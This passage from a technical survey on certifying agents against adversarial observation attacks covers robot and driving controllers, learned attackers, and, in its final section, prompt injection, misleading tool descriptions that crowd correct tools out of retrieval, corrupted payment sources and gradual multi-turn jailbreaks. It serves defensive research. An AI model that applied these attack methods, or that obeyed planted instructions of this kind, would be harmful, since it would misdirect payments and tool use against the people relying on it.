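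The guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. They allow for an error in the state estimate at the start of each plan, but not for a new false observation at every later step. Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin for model error by conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a bound that new errors will stay within with a stated probability. This works if the new data comes from the same distribution as the held-out data, but an attacker can make the distributions differ.

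### Certifying a state predictor and then the controller

An agent that sees images can first estimate the state and then choose its action from the estimate. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) calls this partially supervised reinforcement learning. In their driving simulations, one network reads an image and predicts the positions of the two nearest vehicles, and a second network chooses the action. Training the first network requires the true positions, which the simulator provides.

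The certificate follows the same two stages. For a perturbation budget ε, bound propagation computes a set that contains every position the first network could predict from images within ε of the original. A second calculation bounds each action's value over this set and keeps every action that could have the highest value. A tree search called TASC then explores these actions in the simulator, much as CROP-LoRE does, but it looks for unsafe states instead of the lowest return. If it finds none up to the horizon, it certifies ε and tries a larger budget.

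This proof doesn't require an accurate state predictor. TASC runs it on the image the simulator produces in each state, so the tree includes the consequences of any mistakes the predictor makes on unperturbed images. TASC also checks safety against the true positions.

However, splitting the calculation in two can loosen the bound. If every permitted perturbation shifts both predicted vehicles in the same direction, the box around the predictions still includes cases where they shift in opposite directions. The controller might brake in one of these cases, and TASC would then have to explore an action that no attacker could cause.

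Wu and colleagues tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps on a three-lane highway, a two-way road and a highway exit. At 10 steps, TASC examined less than 0.01% of the full tree. Agents given ordinary training or standard training against attacks had no meaningful certified budget. Training the whole agent on provable bounds and then giving the state predictor an additional, separate update produced the best overall balance between normal reward and certified safety.

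The proof assumes a known starting state and a deterministic world that the simulator reproduces, including the behaviour of other drivers. It does not cover real images. On a real road, the car could use its camera for the first image, but a simulator would still have to generate the images for all later states in the tree.

### An image generator in place of the camera

TASC needs an image only at individual states, whereas reachability analysis has to bound the images from a whole region of states. In 2022, Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Its generator turns a state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, into an image. A second network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Connecting the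 generator to the controller gives a single network that maps states to actions, so it can be analyzed with the methods for controllers that take the state as input.

Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead, but the set of images that a particular generator can produce for that distance has an exact definition. A proof that uses the generator in place of the camera therefore covers only the images the generator can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) say in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

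The first example is the taxiing aircraft, with a grid of 128 × 128 cells for its position and heading. The earlier method bounded the steering separately from the state and rounded the result to whole cells after every step. Its enclosure settled on 661 cells. Keeping the link between state and steering reduced this to 383, and rounding only after every second step reduced it to 240.

The second example is a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. It makes a new decision 20 times a second, and the grid has 100 × 100 cells for distance and speed. With rounding at every step, the method could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle. At 0.3 metres per second, a car moves 1.5 centimetres between decisions. The cells are 60 centimetres wide, so a car near the edge of one may enter the next, and the calculation must then include every position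 in that cell. The range of possible positions can therefore grow by a whole cell at every step until it reaches the obstacle.

Analysing three steps at once certified 2,669 cells. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, and 3,868 remained inconclusive. Slowing the controller to 10 decisions a second cut the inconclusive share from 38.7% to 7.4%, but the car then braked slightly worse, so a higher certified share doesn't always mean a safer controller.

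Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, certified 6,536 of the original problem's 10,000 cells and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the certified cells needed a calculation that works backwards from the unsafe set. The full analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

However, the generator in this complete result imitates the camera poorly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, its images score 0.449 against held-out frames. Akinwande and colleagues also trained their own generator, a "world model" whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting. It scores 0.713 on the same greyscale task and 0.823 on a colour version. In colour, they certified 4,677 cells and found failures in 3,498 within 550 hours. Nearly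 all of the remaining 1,825 cells are still unanalysed.

Physical latent variables make the guarantee easier to interpret. Cai and colleagues let four latent variables vary by ±0.01, but nobody can say what weather or lighting that covers. With the world model, the certified range is itself a range of such conditions. The proof allows these conditions to change between images, which is sound but probably makes the bounds looser than necessary.

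More accurate vision networks can be harder to verify. In 10-hour tests, Akinwande and colleagues certified 120 cells for a small convolutional network that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average. They certified only 10 cells for a much larger network with attention layers, which had an average error of 0.17 metres.

### Which images the proof covers

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so the generator produces only one image for each state. Training pushes the generator to be most accurate on the pixels that influence the controller, and to produce images that lead the controller to act as it would on the real ones. In a braking task and three standard control tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN.

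Part of this gain comes from checking the controller on fewer images. A generator with latent variables covers many images per state, while a deterministic one covers a single image and leaves out changes in light or weather. If those changes affect the controller, the narrower bounds don't account for the effect.

Geng and colleagues also improved how the program splits the starting set. Some regions remain inconclusive because they contain both safe and unsafe starts, so the program splits them near the estimated boundary between the two. Other regions remain inconclusive because the bounds are too loose, even though all the starts have the same outcome. The program splits those along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. For a cart-pole system with four state variables, splitting this way reduced the inconclusive share from 21.9% to 8.2%.

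A generator's range doesn't normally include deliberate changes to individual pixels. To cover them, one can add a bounded perturbation to each pixel of the generated image before the controller receives it. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, this adds 1,024 inputs per step and usually loosens the bounds.

The calculation can also account for the difference between real and generated images by bounding how much it changes the controller's action. If the action on any real image is within some distance of an action on a generated image for the same state, it can treat this distance as a disturbance to the action, as with observation errors. The proof then applies to the real camera, provided that the bound holds for every real image, an assumption that needs supporting data.

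### Reporting the proof, the assumption and the evidence

A guarantee of this kind has three parts that can fail independently, so the table lists them separately for four of the results. The last result, the taxiing analysis by Lin and colleagues, needs no image generator because it assumes a limit on the error of the state estimate.

| Result | What the calculation covers | What it assumes about the real system | Evidence for the assumption |
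|---|---|---|---|
| CAROL | Return in the learned model, with a prediction error of up to η at each step | Real transitions stay within η of the model, even under attack | 90% of held-out transitions do |
| TASC | No unsafe state within 5 to 15 steps from a given start in the simulator | Real traffic and images match the simulator | None beyond the simulator |
| Braking with colour images | Safe braking from 4,677 of 10,000 cells, for every image the world model can produce | Real images lead to actions that these images also cause | Similarity of 0.823 to held-out simulated frames |
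| Taxiing | The aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if estimation errors stay within set limits | Every estimate stays within the limits | 99.68% of simulated test images do |

For CAROL, "covers" is the right word rather than "proves", because its reported averages still lack the correction for sampling error.

Certification can depend on small changes in the assumed error limits. When Lin and colleagues widened the limits to cover 99.7% of the test images instead of 99.68%, they could no longer certify the same controller, but they found other controller settings that were safe with the wider limits.

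For the test system, suppose that a learned model replaces the equation of motion and predicts the next position to within 0.02. The report would then read:

- **Proof:** If every observation error is at most 0.1 and every prediction error at most 0.02, a vehicle that starts within 0.5 of the centre stays in the safe region for any number of steps. Its largest possible distance follows r(t+1) = 0.5·r(t) + 0.07, which falls from 0.5 towards 0.14.
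- **Assumption:** The prediction error stays within 0.02 for all positions up to 0.5 and all actions up to 0.3 in either direction.
- **Evidence:** None of 6,000 held-out transitions from this region exceeded the limit. If they are representative, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.05% of transitions exceed it, so all 100 steps of an episode stay within the limit with a probability of about 95%.

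The proof covers any number of steps, but the evidence supports only about 100. Collecting more data would help, but it's easier to work out how large a prediction error the proof can tolerate. The safe region remains invariant for errors of up to 0.45, more than 20 times the measured limit. The data then has to support only the much weaker claim that no prediction is wrong by more than 0.45, but across the whole safe region and for actions of up to 0.55.

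## Measuring how tight a bound is and choosing a method

Suppose an agent scores 95 without an attack and 80 under the most harmful attack found, and its certificate guarantees a score of at least 50. The true worst-case score is somewhere between 50 and 80, so the worst possible attack lowers the agent's score by 15 to 45 points.

A wide gap can come from a loose proof, a weak attack, or a certificate that covers perturbations the attack never tries. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies four robots that share an 8 × 8 grid and read a small map of zeros and ones. The attack keeps every perturbed value between 0 and 1, so it can only lower ones and raise zeros. A smoothing certificate also covers perturbations that raise ones and lower zeros.

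Plotting both numbers against the perturbation budget helps find the cause of the gap between them. At a budget of zero, both equal the unattacked return, apart from sampling error. The smallest budget at which they separate is the easiest case to examine in detail or to solve exactly on a smaller version of the task.

### Training a stronger attacker

Many attacks choose each perturbation separately. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, for example, searches for the observation that changes the current action most, even if the change does no lasting harm. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacker on whole episodes. A neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the budget before the agent acts on the perturbed observation. This attack doesn't require the agent's weights.

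The table shows average returns for four simulated robots with ordinary training. Robust Sarsa is an intermediate method that learns the long-run value of each action, then picks perturbations that lead to low-value actions.

| Robot | Largest error per reading | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
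| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

MAD was even more misleading for robots trained to be robust. It lowered HalfCheetah's return only from 3,632 to 3,624, while the learned attacker lowered it to 3,028. Ant's average return rose from 4,292 to 4,662 under MAD but fell to 2,511 under the learned attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents against such attackers, updating the two in turn, and called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Later papers call the attacker SA-RL. It has to output one number for every component of the observation, which means 7,056 numbers for an 84 × 84 Atari frame. In PA-AD, a 2022 successor, a learned attacker chooses only the direction in which to push the agent's action, and a gradient calculation then finds a perturbation that does so. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic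 for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this makes inputs as large as Atari frames manageable.

You can't always tell from an attack's name which method somebody ran. For example, *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents with visual world models, describes PA-AD as a policy that outputs the perturbation itself, but that is the design of SA-RL, a different attack.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists another attack, from 2024, that links perturbations across time. A per-step certificate covers this attack if each perturbation stays within the budget. Against an agent without memory, a perfectly trained attacker would gain nothing by linking perturbations. So if linked perturbations do more harm to such an agent in practice, the earlier attacks had not found the worst case.

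An attack that uses more computation doesn't necessarily do more damage either. In Ahmed's tests, a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20 per value cut the success rate of unprotected robots from 95.8% to 2.5%. A ten-step attack with the same budget and five random restarts cut it only to 72.5%. Both attacks try to change each robot's action, and doing this more thoroughly doesn't necessarily hurt the team more.

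### How many attackers are enough

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The attackers were trained with many different settings, because the settings that worked best against one agent often failed against another. A small, fixed set of attackers can therefore make an agent look robust when nobody has tuned an attack for it.

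The strongest type of attack also varied between agents. On Walker2d, an agent trained against PA-AD attackers kept a return of 4,701 under SA-RL but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. An agent trained with Advis, the paper's own method, did worst under SA-RL, with a return of 2,155, compared with 3,190 under Robust Sarsa. Testing six training methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or nearly a year on a single core.

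Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest return over all attackers, or the average over the worst few per cent. An agent can have a high average return over all attackers and still fail completely against a few of them. Only the lowest return matters for comparison with a certificate.

Their published returns need two adjustments before they can be compared with a certificate for the mean. First, they are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarter of the episodes, while the certificate bounds the ordinary mean. Second, the lowest of 2,328 sampled averages is low partly by chance, so running the attacker that produced it on a fresh set of episodes would give an unbiased estimate.

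### Matching the budget and the noise

An attack gives a valid upper bound only if it stays within the certificate's budget, and even then the bound may be poor. For example, changing every pixel of an Atari frame by one grey level adds up to a Euclidean size of 3.3 over 100 steps, so the damage from such an attack is no evidence about a certificate for a whole-episode budget of 1.

Most learned attackers are limited separately at each step. To test a whole-episode certificate, one can give the attacker its remaining budget as an extra input and shrink any perturbation that exceeds it. The attacker can then learn when to save its budget. Kumar and colleagues instead tried several thresholds for how harmful a wrong action had to be before the attack used any budget, and kept the lowest return for each budget size.

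The agent's noise makes gradient attacks harder. Kumar and colleagues averaged the action values over 128 noise draws when searching for a perturbation. But the agent acts on a single new draw, so a perturbation that changes the best action on average may not change the actual one. They suggest this is one reason their smoothed agents did so much better than their certificates guaranteed. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could play directly against the noisy agent, so its average reward would include the effect of the noise.

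### The true risk in the test system

For the test system with smoothing noise of σ = 0.3, we can work out the worst case almost exactly. If two episodes have the same start and the same noise but only one is attacked, each step halves the distance between the two vehicles and adds at most 0.05, so they are never more than 0.1 apart. The attacked vehicle therefore stays safe whenever the other one stays within 0.9 of the centre.

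Without an attack, the position follows a bell curve whose standard deviation never exceeds 0.173. Once the effect of the start has faded, 0.9 is 5.2 standard deviations from the centre. The chances of passing 0.9 on either side, summed over 100 steps, total at most 0.00003, including the riskier first few steps after a start at 0.5. An attacker who always pushes outwards in the same direction causes a failure in about 0.000013 of episodes. The true worst-case risk lies between these two numbers, but policy smoothing can't rule out a risk of 0.60.

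Experiments alone would not show whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose, because 10,000 episodes of the steady push would most likely produce no failures. The table compares the certified probabilities that the same noisy policy stays safe.

| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | 0.40 | nearly 0 |
| Reachability, counting noise above 0.9 as failure | 0.76 | 0.07 |
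| Interval MDP with two zones | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Barrier function exp(12·x²) | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Comparison with an unattacked episode | 0.99997 | 0.9997 |

The last method needs a proof that the agent and its environment shrink any difference between two episodes. Given that proof, simulation can replace the formula for the bell curve. For example, if the vehicle stays within 0.9 in all of 3,000 unattacked episodes, the certified probability of staying safe is 0.999 at 95% confidence.

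Without the noise, the tree search, the grid, reachability analysis and the invariant set all certify the full return of 100 over 100 steps.

### Where the looseness comes from

Policy smoothing's guarantee must hold even in an environment where one early error ruins the rest of the episode. This makes the bound looser than necessary for the test system, where a perturbation from ten steps ago moves the vehicle by less than 0.0001. After a tiny allowance for older errors, only the last ten observations matter, so the relevant budget is 0.1·√10 = 0.32 at every step, however long the episode. With this budget, the same theorem certifies a return of about 98 over 100 steps instead of 75, and about 979 over 1,000 steps instead of 95.

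Set-based methods lose accuracy when they don't track how quantities depend on each other. With separate ranges for position and action, the certified return of the noise-free test system falls from 100 to 2. They also lose accuracy when they replace a curved function with flat bounds, though longer computation can sometimes reduce this loss. In the equations of the Unicycle benchmark, speed is multiplied by the sine or cosine of the heading. Akinwande and colleagues compared two ways of bounding these products without splitting. Bounding each product as a whole took 12 seconds. Bounding its parts separately and then combining them took 88 seconds, but the resulting set of states had less than a third of the volume.

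Bounds based on changes in the action probabilities are calculated as if every changed action lost all later rewards, although in the test system a changed action usually doesn't reduce the reward.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main methods and the largest cases from the preceding sections. All of them cover attackers who react to the agent, if the agent meets the theorem's conditions.

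| | Policy smoothing | Tree of possible actions | Robust decision process on a grid | Reachability analysis | Invariant set or barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Many unattacked episodes | Short list of actions, deterministic simulator that can restore states | Transition probabilities or equations of motion | Equations of motion and network weights | The same, plus a candidate set or function |
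| Attacker's budget | Euclidean, whole episode | Per step | Per step, or whole episode with extra states | Per step | Per step |
| Quantity bounded | Mean or percentile of the return, chance of an event | Lowest return from one start | Mean return or chance of safety, from every start | Safety or lowest return, from a set of starts | Safety for any number of steps; a chance over T steps if noise is unbounded |
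| Confidence | Usually 95% | Falls with each state tested by sampling; no sampling error with bound propagation | No sampling error | No sampling error | No sampling error |
| Cost of more state dimensions | None directly | None directly | Exponential | Moderate, but exponential if the program must split the set | Exponential in the worst case |
| Cost of a larger network | Longer running time | Longer running time or looser bounds | Longer running time and looser bounds for each cell | Longer running time and looser bounds | Longer running time and looser bounds |
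| Cost of a longer horizon | Bound falls as ε·√T grows | Exponential in the number of vulnerable steps | Proportional running time | Proportional running time, but errors may build up | None for an invariant set |
| Largest case | Atari images, 500 steps | Atari images, 200 steps | 3 dimensions, 20 seconds | 72 dimensions, 100 steps, no false observations | 8 dimensions, no false observations |

The largest cases in the last two columns leave out false observations, so they show how far the calculations scale but don't certify anything against the attackers considered here. CAROL did include false observations, and it gave useful bounds for only 10 to 20 steps.

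### A decision procedure

1. Write down the claim: the norm and budget of the perturbations, the quantity to bound, the horizon, the starting states and the confidence level.
2. Attack the agent within that budget. If an attack already breaks the claim, no sound method can prove it, so change the agent or the claim.
3. If equations of motion are available and the state has up to about four dimensions, compute the worst case on a grid. This covers every start and gives both safety and return.
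4. For larger systems with known equations, use reachability analysis with the observation errors as extra inputs. If the enclosure at some later step fits inside the starting set, and every enclosure up to then is safe, the system stays safe for any number of steps.
5. If there is only a deterministic simulator and the agent has a short list of actions, try to certify each action. If a few steps remain vulnerable, search the tree of trajectories from the starts that matter.
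6. If the environment is random or the actions are continuous, and there are no equations, consider policy smoothing. Divide ε·√T by the largest σ at which the agent still performs well. If the result is above 3.4, even 10,000 perfect episodes can't certify a 50% chance of success.
7. If none of these works, learn a model of the environment, bound its error, and state the guarantee as conditional on that error.

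The second step comes early because attacks usually take less compute than proofs, and a good attack puts an upper limit on what any certificate could guarantee.

Combining methods often works better than using any single one. One can merge two sound bounds on the same quantity by taking the higher one, although two sampled bounds with 95% confidence each then give only 90% together. Different methods can also cover different parts of an episode. Reachability analysis can follow the system through a difficult start until all its possible states lie inside an invariant set, which covers the rest of the episode. If a proof shows that old errors fade, policy smoothing needs to count only recent ones, as in the test system.

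### Errors that void a certificate

Ahmed's robots have an average certified radius of 0.141 in the Euclidean norm, but the attacks are measured in the maximum norm. An error of 0.20 in each of the 75 input values has a Euclidean size of 1.73, about twelve times the certified radius. A radius of 0.141 covers every maximum-norm attack only up to about 0.016 per value. The certificate and a good result against attacks of 0.20 are both useful, but neither confirms the other.

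Ahmed's certificate applies to a smoothed version of the policy, which chooses actions by a vote over many noisy copies of the observation. Ahmed deploys the policy without smoothing, because smoothing lowers its success rate from about 95% to 65%, and therefore uses the certificate only to compare training methods. Even that comparison can mislead, because the training method with the largest certified radius, 0.207, produced a deployed policy that succeeded only 57.5% of the time without an attack and 0.8% under the worst attack.

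**Tuning on the certification sample.** Suppose a designer certifies 20 noise levels at 95% confidence each and reports the best. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is too high can reach 64%, and the highest bound is more likely than the others to be one of these. The designer can avoid this problem by choosing the noise level on one set of episodes and certifying it on another, or by using an error probability of 0.05/20 for each bound. For an average over 10,000 episodes, the smaller error probability raises the correction only from 1.2% to 1.7% of the range of returns.

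**Floating-point error.** Proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. The deployed network may add its terms in a different order from the verifier, so a result very close to the limit could fall on the wrong side of it. The verifier should round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and the certificate should leave a margin for rounding on the deployed machine.

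CORA certified the cart-pole system only for a region with less than 3% of the original starting volume. Reporting the result without stating that region would claim safety for starts that the calculation never covered. Presenting a bound on the average over random starts as a bound for every start overclaims in the same way.

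## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and carries them out by calling tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. After each call it reads the result and decides what to do next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's observations as the user's instructions, tool results, entries from its memory and messages from other agents. Strangers wrote much of this text. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it.

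Here the page is the observation and the planted instruction is the perturbation. But much of what made proofs possible for vehicles and games is missing. No equations describe how a website or a colleague will respond. A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, so no program can list the states. Tasks can run to hundreds of steps, and errors don't fade as they do in the test system. Planted text usually stays in the agent's context, where the agent rereads it at each later step. Syed and colleagues add that persistent memory can carry the text into later sessions.

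### What counts as a small change to a text

Text has no natural norm for measuring the size of a perturbation. Adding a zero to "pay £100" changes one character and multiplies the payment by ten, while rewording a paragraph may change 200 characters without changing its meaning. A limit on the number of changed characters is easy to define, but it is a poor measure of the harm a perturbation can do.

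Randomised smoothing needs noise that hides the perturbation. For text, this noise could be random word deletion. Suppose the system deletes each word of every observation with probability 0.9 before the agent reads it. If an attacker inserts m words, all of them are deleted with probability 0.9^m, and the agent then reads what it would have read without the attack. An agent that succeeds with probability p under this noise without an attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.9^m·p under attack. This bound is 59% of p for five inserted words but 0.5% of p for 50, and the agent has to work from a tenth of the text. In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) also consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier that reads whole transcripts.

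Researchers have therefore restricted the attacker in other ways. They may allow the attacker to add a few tools to a marketplace, shift the values in a record within stated limits, or take over a set number of sources. If the attacker can write anything, the proof has to be about the software around the model, since nobody can bound what the model will do.

### Sampling against a simulated attacker

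An agent with hundreds of tools first has to pick one. A search program, the retriever, compares the request with the tools' descriptions and passes the closest matches to the language model, which makes the choice. In an open marketplace, anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, introduced ToolCert to measure how often the agent still picks a suitable tool. The attacker can add five tools to a pool of 300 but can't change the other tools, the retriever or the model. One trial works as follows:

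1. Draw a user request at random from a benchmark, in one of several wordings.
2. Have a second language model write the descriptions of five misleading tools.
3. Let the retriever select ten candidates and the agent choose one of them.
4. If the choice is wrong, count the trial as a failure. If it is right, show it to the attacker, who rewrites the five tools, and go back to step 3, for up to ten rounds.

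Yeon and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for the success probability from the share of successful trials and report its lower end. For four small open-weight models, this lower end was close to zero under the two most damaging attacks. One attack added tools that looked more attractive than the right one, and the other added tools that crowded the right one out of the ten candidates. Crowding removed the right tool from the list in 91% of cases. In a separate comparison, guaranteeing the right tool a place on the list raised accuracy under attack only from 28% to 44%, so the model often chose wrongly even when the right tool was listed. The test is severe because it has ten rounds, and an agent that chooses correctly 85% of the time in each round gets through all ten in only 20% of trials.

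The lower end of Yeon and colleagues' interval is a bound on success against their simulated attacker, averaged over this set of requests. It doesn't guarantee worst-case performance, as they claim it does. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 trials, which gives an interval from 0.13 to 0.29. A cleverer attacker with the same five tools might reduce success to zero. As with any attack, only the upper end, 0.29, also bounds worst-case success.

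### Worst cases over a declared set of records

Many tools return a record with fixed fields instead of free text, and a perturbation budget can be meaningful for a record. CAGE is a gate that checks an agent's proposed action against such a record before the action is executed. It covers records that are slightly wrong, for example because a stored value is out of date or attributed to the wrong source.

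In Delattre and colleagues' main example, an agent tries to approve a transaction. The record lists a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check. The policy allows approval for scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screening. The perturbation budget allows one wrong source label and a score error of up to 0.10.

- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60.
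- If only the label is wrong, the score is still 0.46, which is below 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56 with a limit of 0.52, so the approval is unsafe.

Checking each kind of error separately would let this transaction through, as it would for any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. Treating two linked quantities separately only loosened the bounds in reachability analysis, but here it makes them unsound, because each check relies on the other field being correct.

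CAGE goes through every permitted label, usually 8 to 18 of them, and finds the worst permitted numbers for each. If the policy has the form w·x ≤ b and the errors have Euclidean size at most ε, the worst value of the left side is w·x + ε·‖w‖. The gate allows the action only if every label passes, and otherwise sends it to a person. Like a robust decision process, CAGE computes a worst case over a declared set, but only for a single step.

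Delattre and colleagues tested the gate on card transactions with a policy written as code. They collected records that looked safe but that some change within the budget would make unsafe. A program that applied the policy exactly to each record as received approved all of them, and a language model acting as judge approved 92%. CAGE approved none, but it also leaves many harmless actions for a human to decide. On ordinary traffic, its exact version cleared 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions about server data.

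The exact version needs a policy that a computer can evaluate. If there are only examples of good and bad decisions, a neural network has to learn the policy, and the certificate then applies to the learned policy rather than the actual one. In the card test, 8.2% of the approvals that one learned version certified were unsafe under the actual policy.

The guarantee also depends on the budget being right. In fault-injection tests, at least 95% of the score errors that the budget was meant to cover stayed within 0.10, but for card data older than about ten seconds, the 95th-percentile error exceeded 0.10. Wrongful approvals made up 1.8% of the system's decisions with data up to a minute old and 7.1% with data up to 120 days old. CAGE's guarantee does not cover a tool that returns an invented record far from the truth. It also does not ensure that the agent chose the right tool or proposed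 a useful action.

### Counting corrupted sources

Forgery calls for an attack budget that limits the number of corrupted sources rather than the size of each change. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker take over up to k sources and write anything in them, and assumes that all other sources are accurate.

Suppose N independent sources state who should receive a payment. A name can be correct only if at most k sources contradict it, because honest sources never do. The central theorem is that an agent may safely act if exactly one possible action is left. If two are left, the same evidence could have come from either of two situations, and whichever action the agent takes is wrong in one of them. This gives two thresholds:

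- With N > k, the agent can act when all sources agree, because at least one of them is honest. An attacker can force it to refuse, but not to pay the wrong person.
- With N > 2k, the honest sources always outnumber the corrupted ones, so the agent can find the right name even under attack. This takes three sources for k = 1 and five for k = 2.

Sources that copy each other aren't independent. If a national sanctions list repeats an entry from the United Nations, corrupting the UN's entry corrupts both. Pandey and colleagues therefore count the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact.

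By this count, real data seldom has enough sources. Of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about 15% appear on the lists of three or more separate authorities, and three-quarters appear on only one. The 15% is probably too high, because some authorities share data. For 16% of 450 JavaScript packages, three witnesses seemed to confirm where the source code came from, but two of the three depended on GitHub, so no package had more than two independent witnesses. Under the theorem, an agent with only one source must not act unless it also has something outside the attacker's reach, such as a register of approved bank accounts.

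In the experiments, agents made payments using five sources, one of which was corrupted in 54 of 80 episodes. The planted text fooled four of five current models every time, and agents that followed those models' proposals made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. When the model read each source separately and a program compared the answers, there were no wrong payments. Zero failures in 54 attacks alone shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/54, or 5.6%, at 95% confidence. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the model reads every honest source correctly. Since one model reads all the sources, a systematic misreading could make every answer wrong.

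### From one step to a whole task

The certificates for records and sources cover one decision each. To cover a task, one can multiply. If an agent stays safe at every step with probability at least p, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for T steps with probability at least p^T. Even a high p shrinks quickly:

| Steps | Bound if p = 0.999 | Failure rate per step needed for 0.99 | Samples without a failure needed |
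|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The last column uses the bound from the smoothing section for n samples without a failure, which is 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Over T steps the bound becomes 0.05^(T/n), and setting this to 0.99 gives n ≈ 298·T. At the 2.5 seconds per model call that Delattre and colleagues report, 300,000 calls run one after another take almost nine days.

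The hard part is meeting the condition "whatever has happened before". Suppose an agent is safe 99.9% of the time at each step after ordinary histories, but always fails after one kind of harmless-looking history that an attacker can bring about in three steps. Multiplying 0.999 over ten steps gives a 0.99 probability of staying safe, while the true worst-case probability is close to zero. If one ordinary history in 1,000 is of this kind, a random sample of 100 histories will include none of them about nine times out of ten.

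Sampling whole tasks avoids this assumption. If 299 tasks of 1,000 steps each run without a failure, the success probability is at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. This takes about as many steps as before and requires no claim about individual steps, but the result holds only for the attacker used in those tasks.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the multiplication work for conversations. They describe a chat as a state-adversarial MDP, where the state is a numerical summary of the dialogue so far and the attacker may change up to five characters of each user message. Strictly speaking, the altered message becomes part of the dialogue, so the attacker changes the true state as well as the observation. They aim to bound the chance that the model gives no harmful answer in k turns.

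The theorem accounts for history by defining p as the lowest probability of a safe turn over every safe state and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues sorted the summaries of 500 harmless conversations into four clusters and estimated the safety of each cluster from 100 samples. These averages don't establish the minimum over all histories. They also acknowledge that the clusters may not cover the conversations an attacker would create. In addition, the model responds to the full text, so two dialogues with nearly the same summary can lead to very different answers.

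Liu and colleagues also try to improve on the product p^k. They define β as a lower limit on the chance that a turn ends safely and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region, and they say that β^k is a better bound whenever β is larger than p. But β can't be larger than p, because every turn that meets both conditions also ends safely. They report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2, which must result from estimating the two numbers separately. Treating the clusters separately helps only if the attacker can't keep the conversation in the weakest one.

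The plain product is therefore the safer number to rely on. For GPT-4o it is 0.44 for five turns and 0.20 for ten, against headline figures of 0.55 and 0.32. Both products correspond to about 0.85 per turn, and at that rate the product would be less than one in ten million after 100 turns.

GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of scripted ten-turn conversations that moved step by step towards a harmful request. Liu and colleagues report that an adaptive version of this attack succeeds almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Neither version stays within five characters of a harmless message, so the certificate does not cover them, although Liu and colleagues take results like the 62% as confirmation that the bounds hold.

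Checks that don't rely on sampling have no sampling error to multiply across decisions, so a gate that is certain to refuse every unsafe action within the budget is as reliable after a million decisions as after one. Delattre and colleagues compared such a gate with a smoothed version of CAGE, whose certificates each have a small chance of being wrong. With a total error probability of 1% spread over 1,000 decisions, the smoothed version could approve only 3.5% of the financial records that were safe throughout the budget. A deterministic version based on a learned network approved 64%, regardless of the number of decisions.

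Even so, actions that are each safe can be unsafe together. An agent allowed to spend up to £1,000 per payment could make ten payments of £900. The gate catches this only if the policy also limits the running total.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

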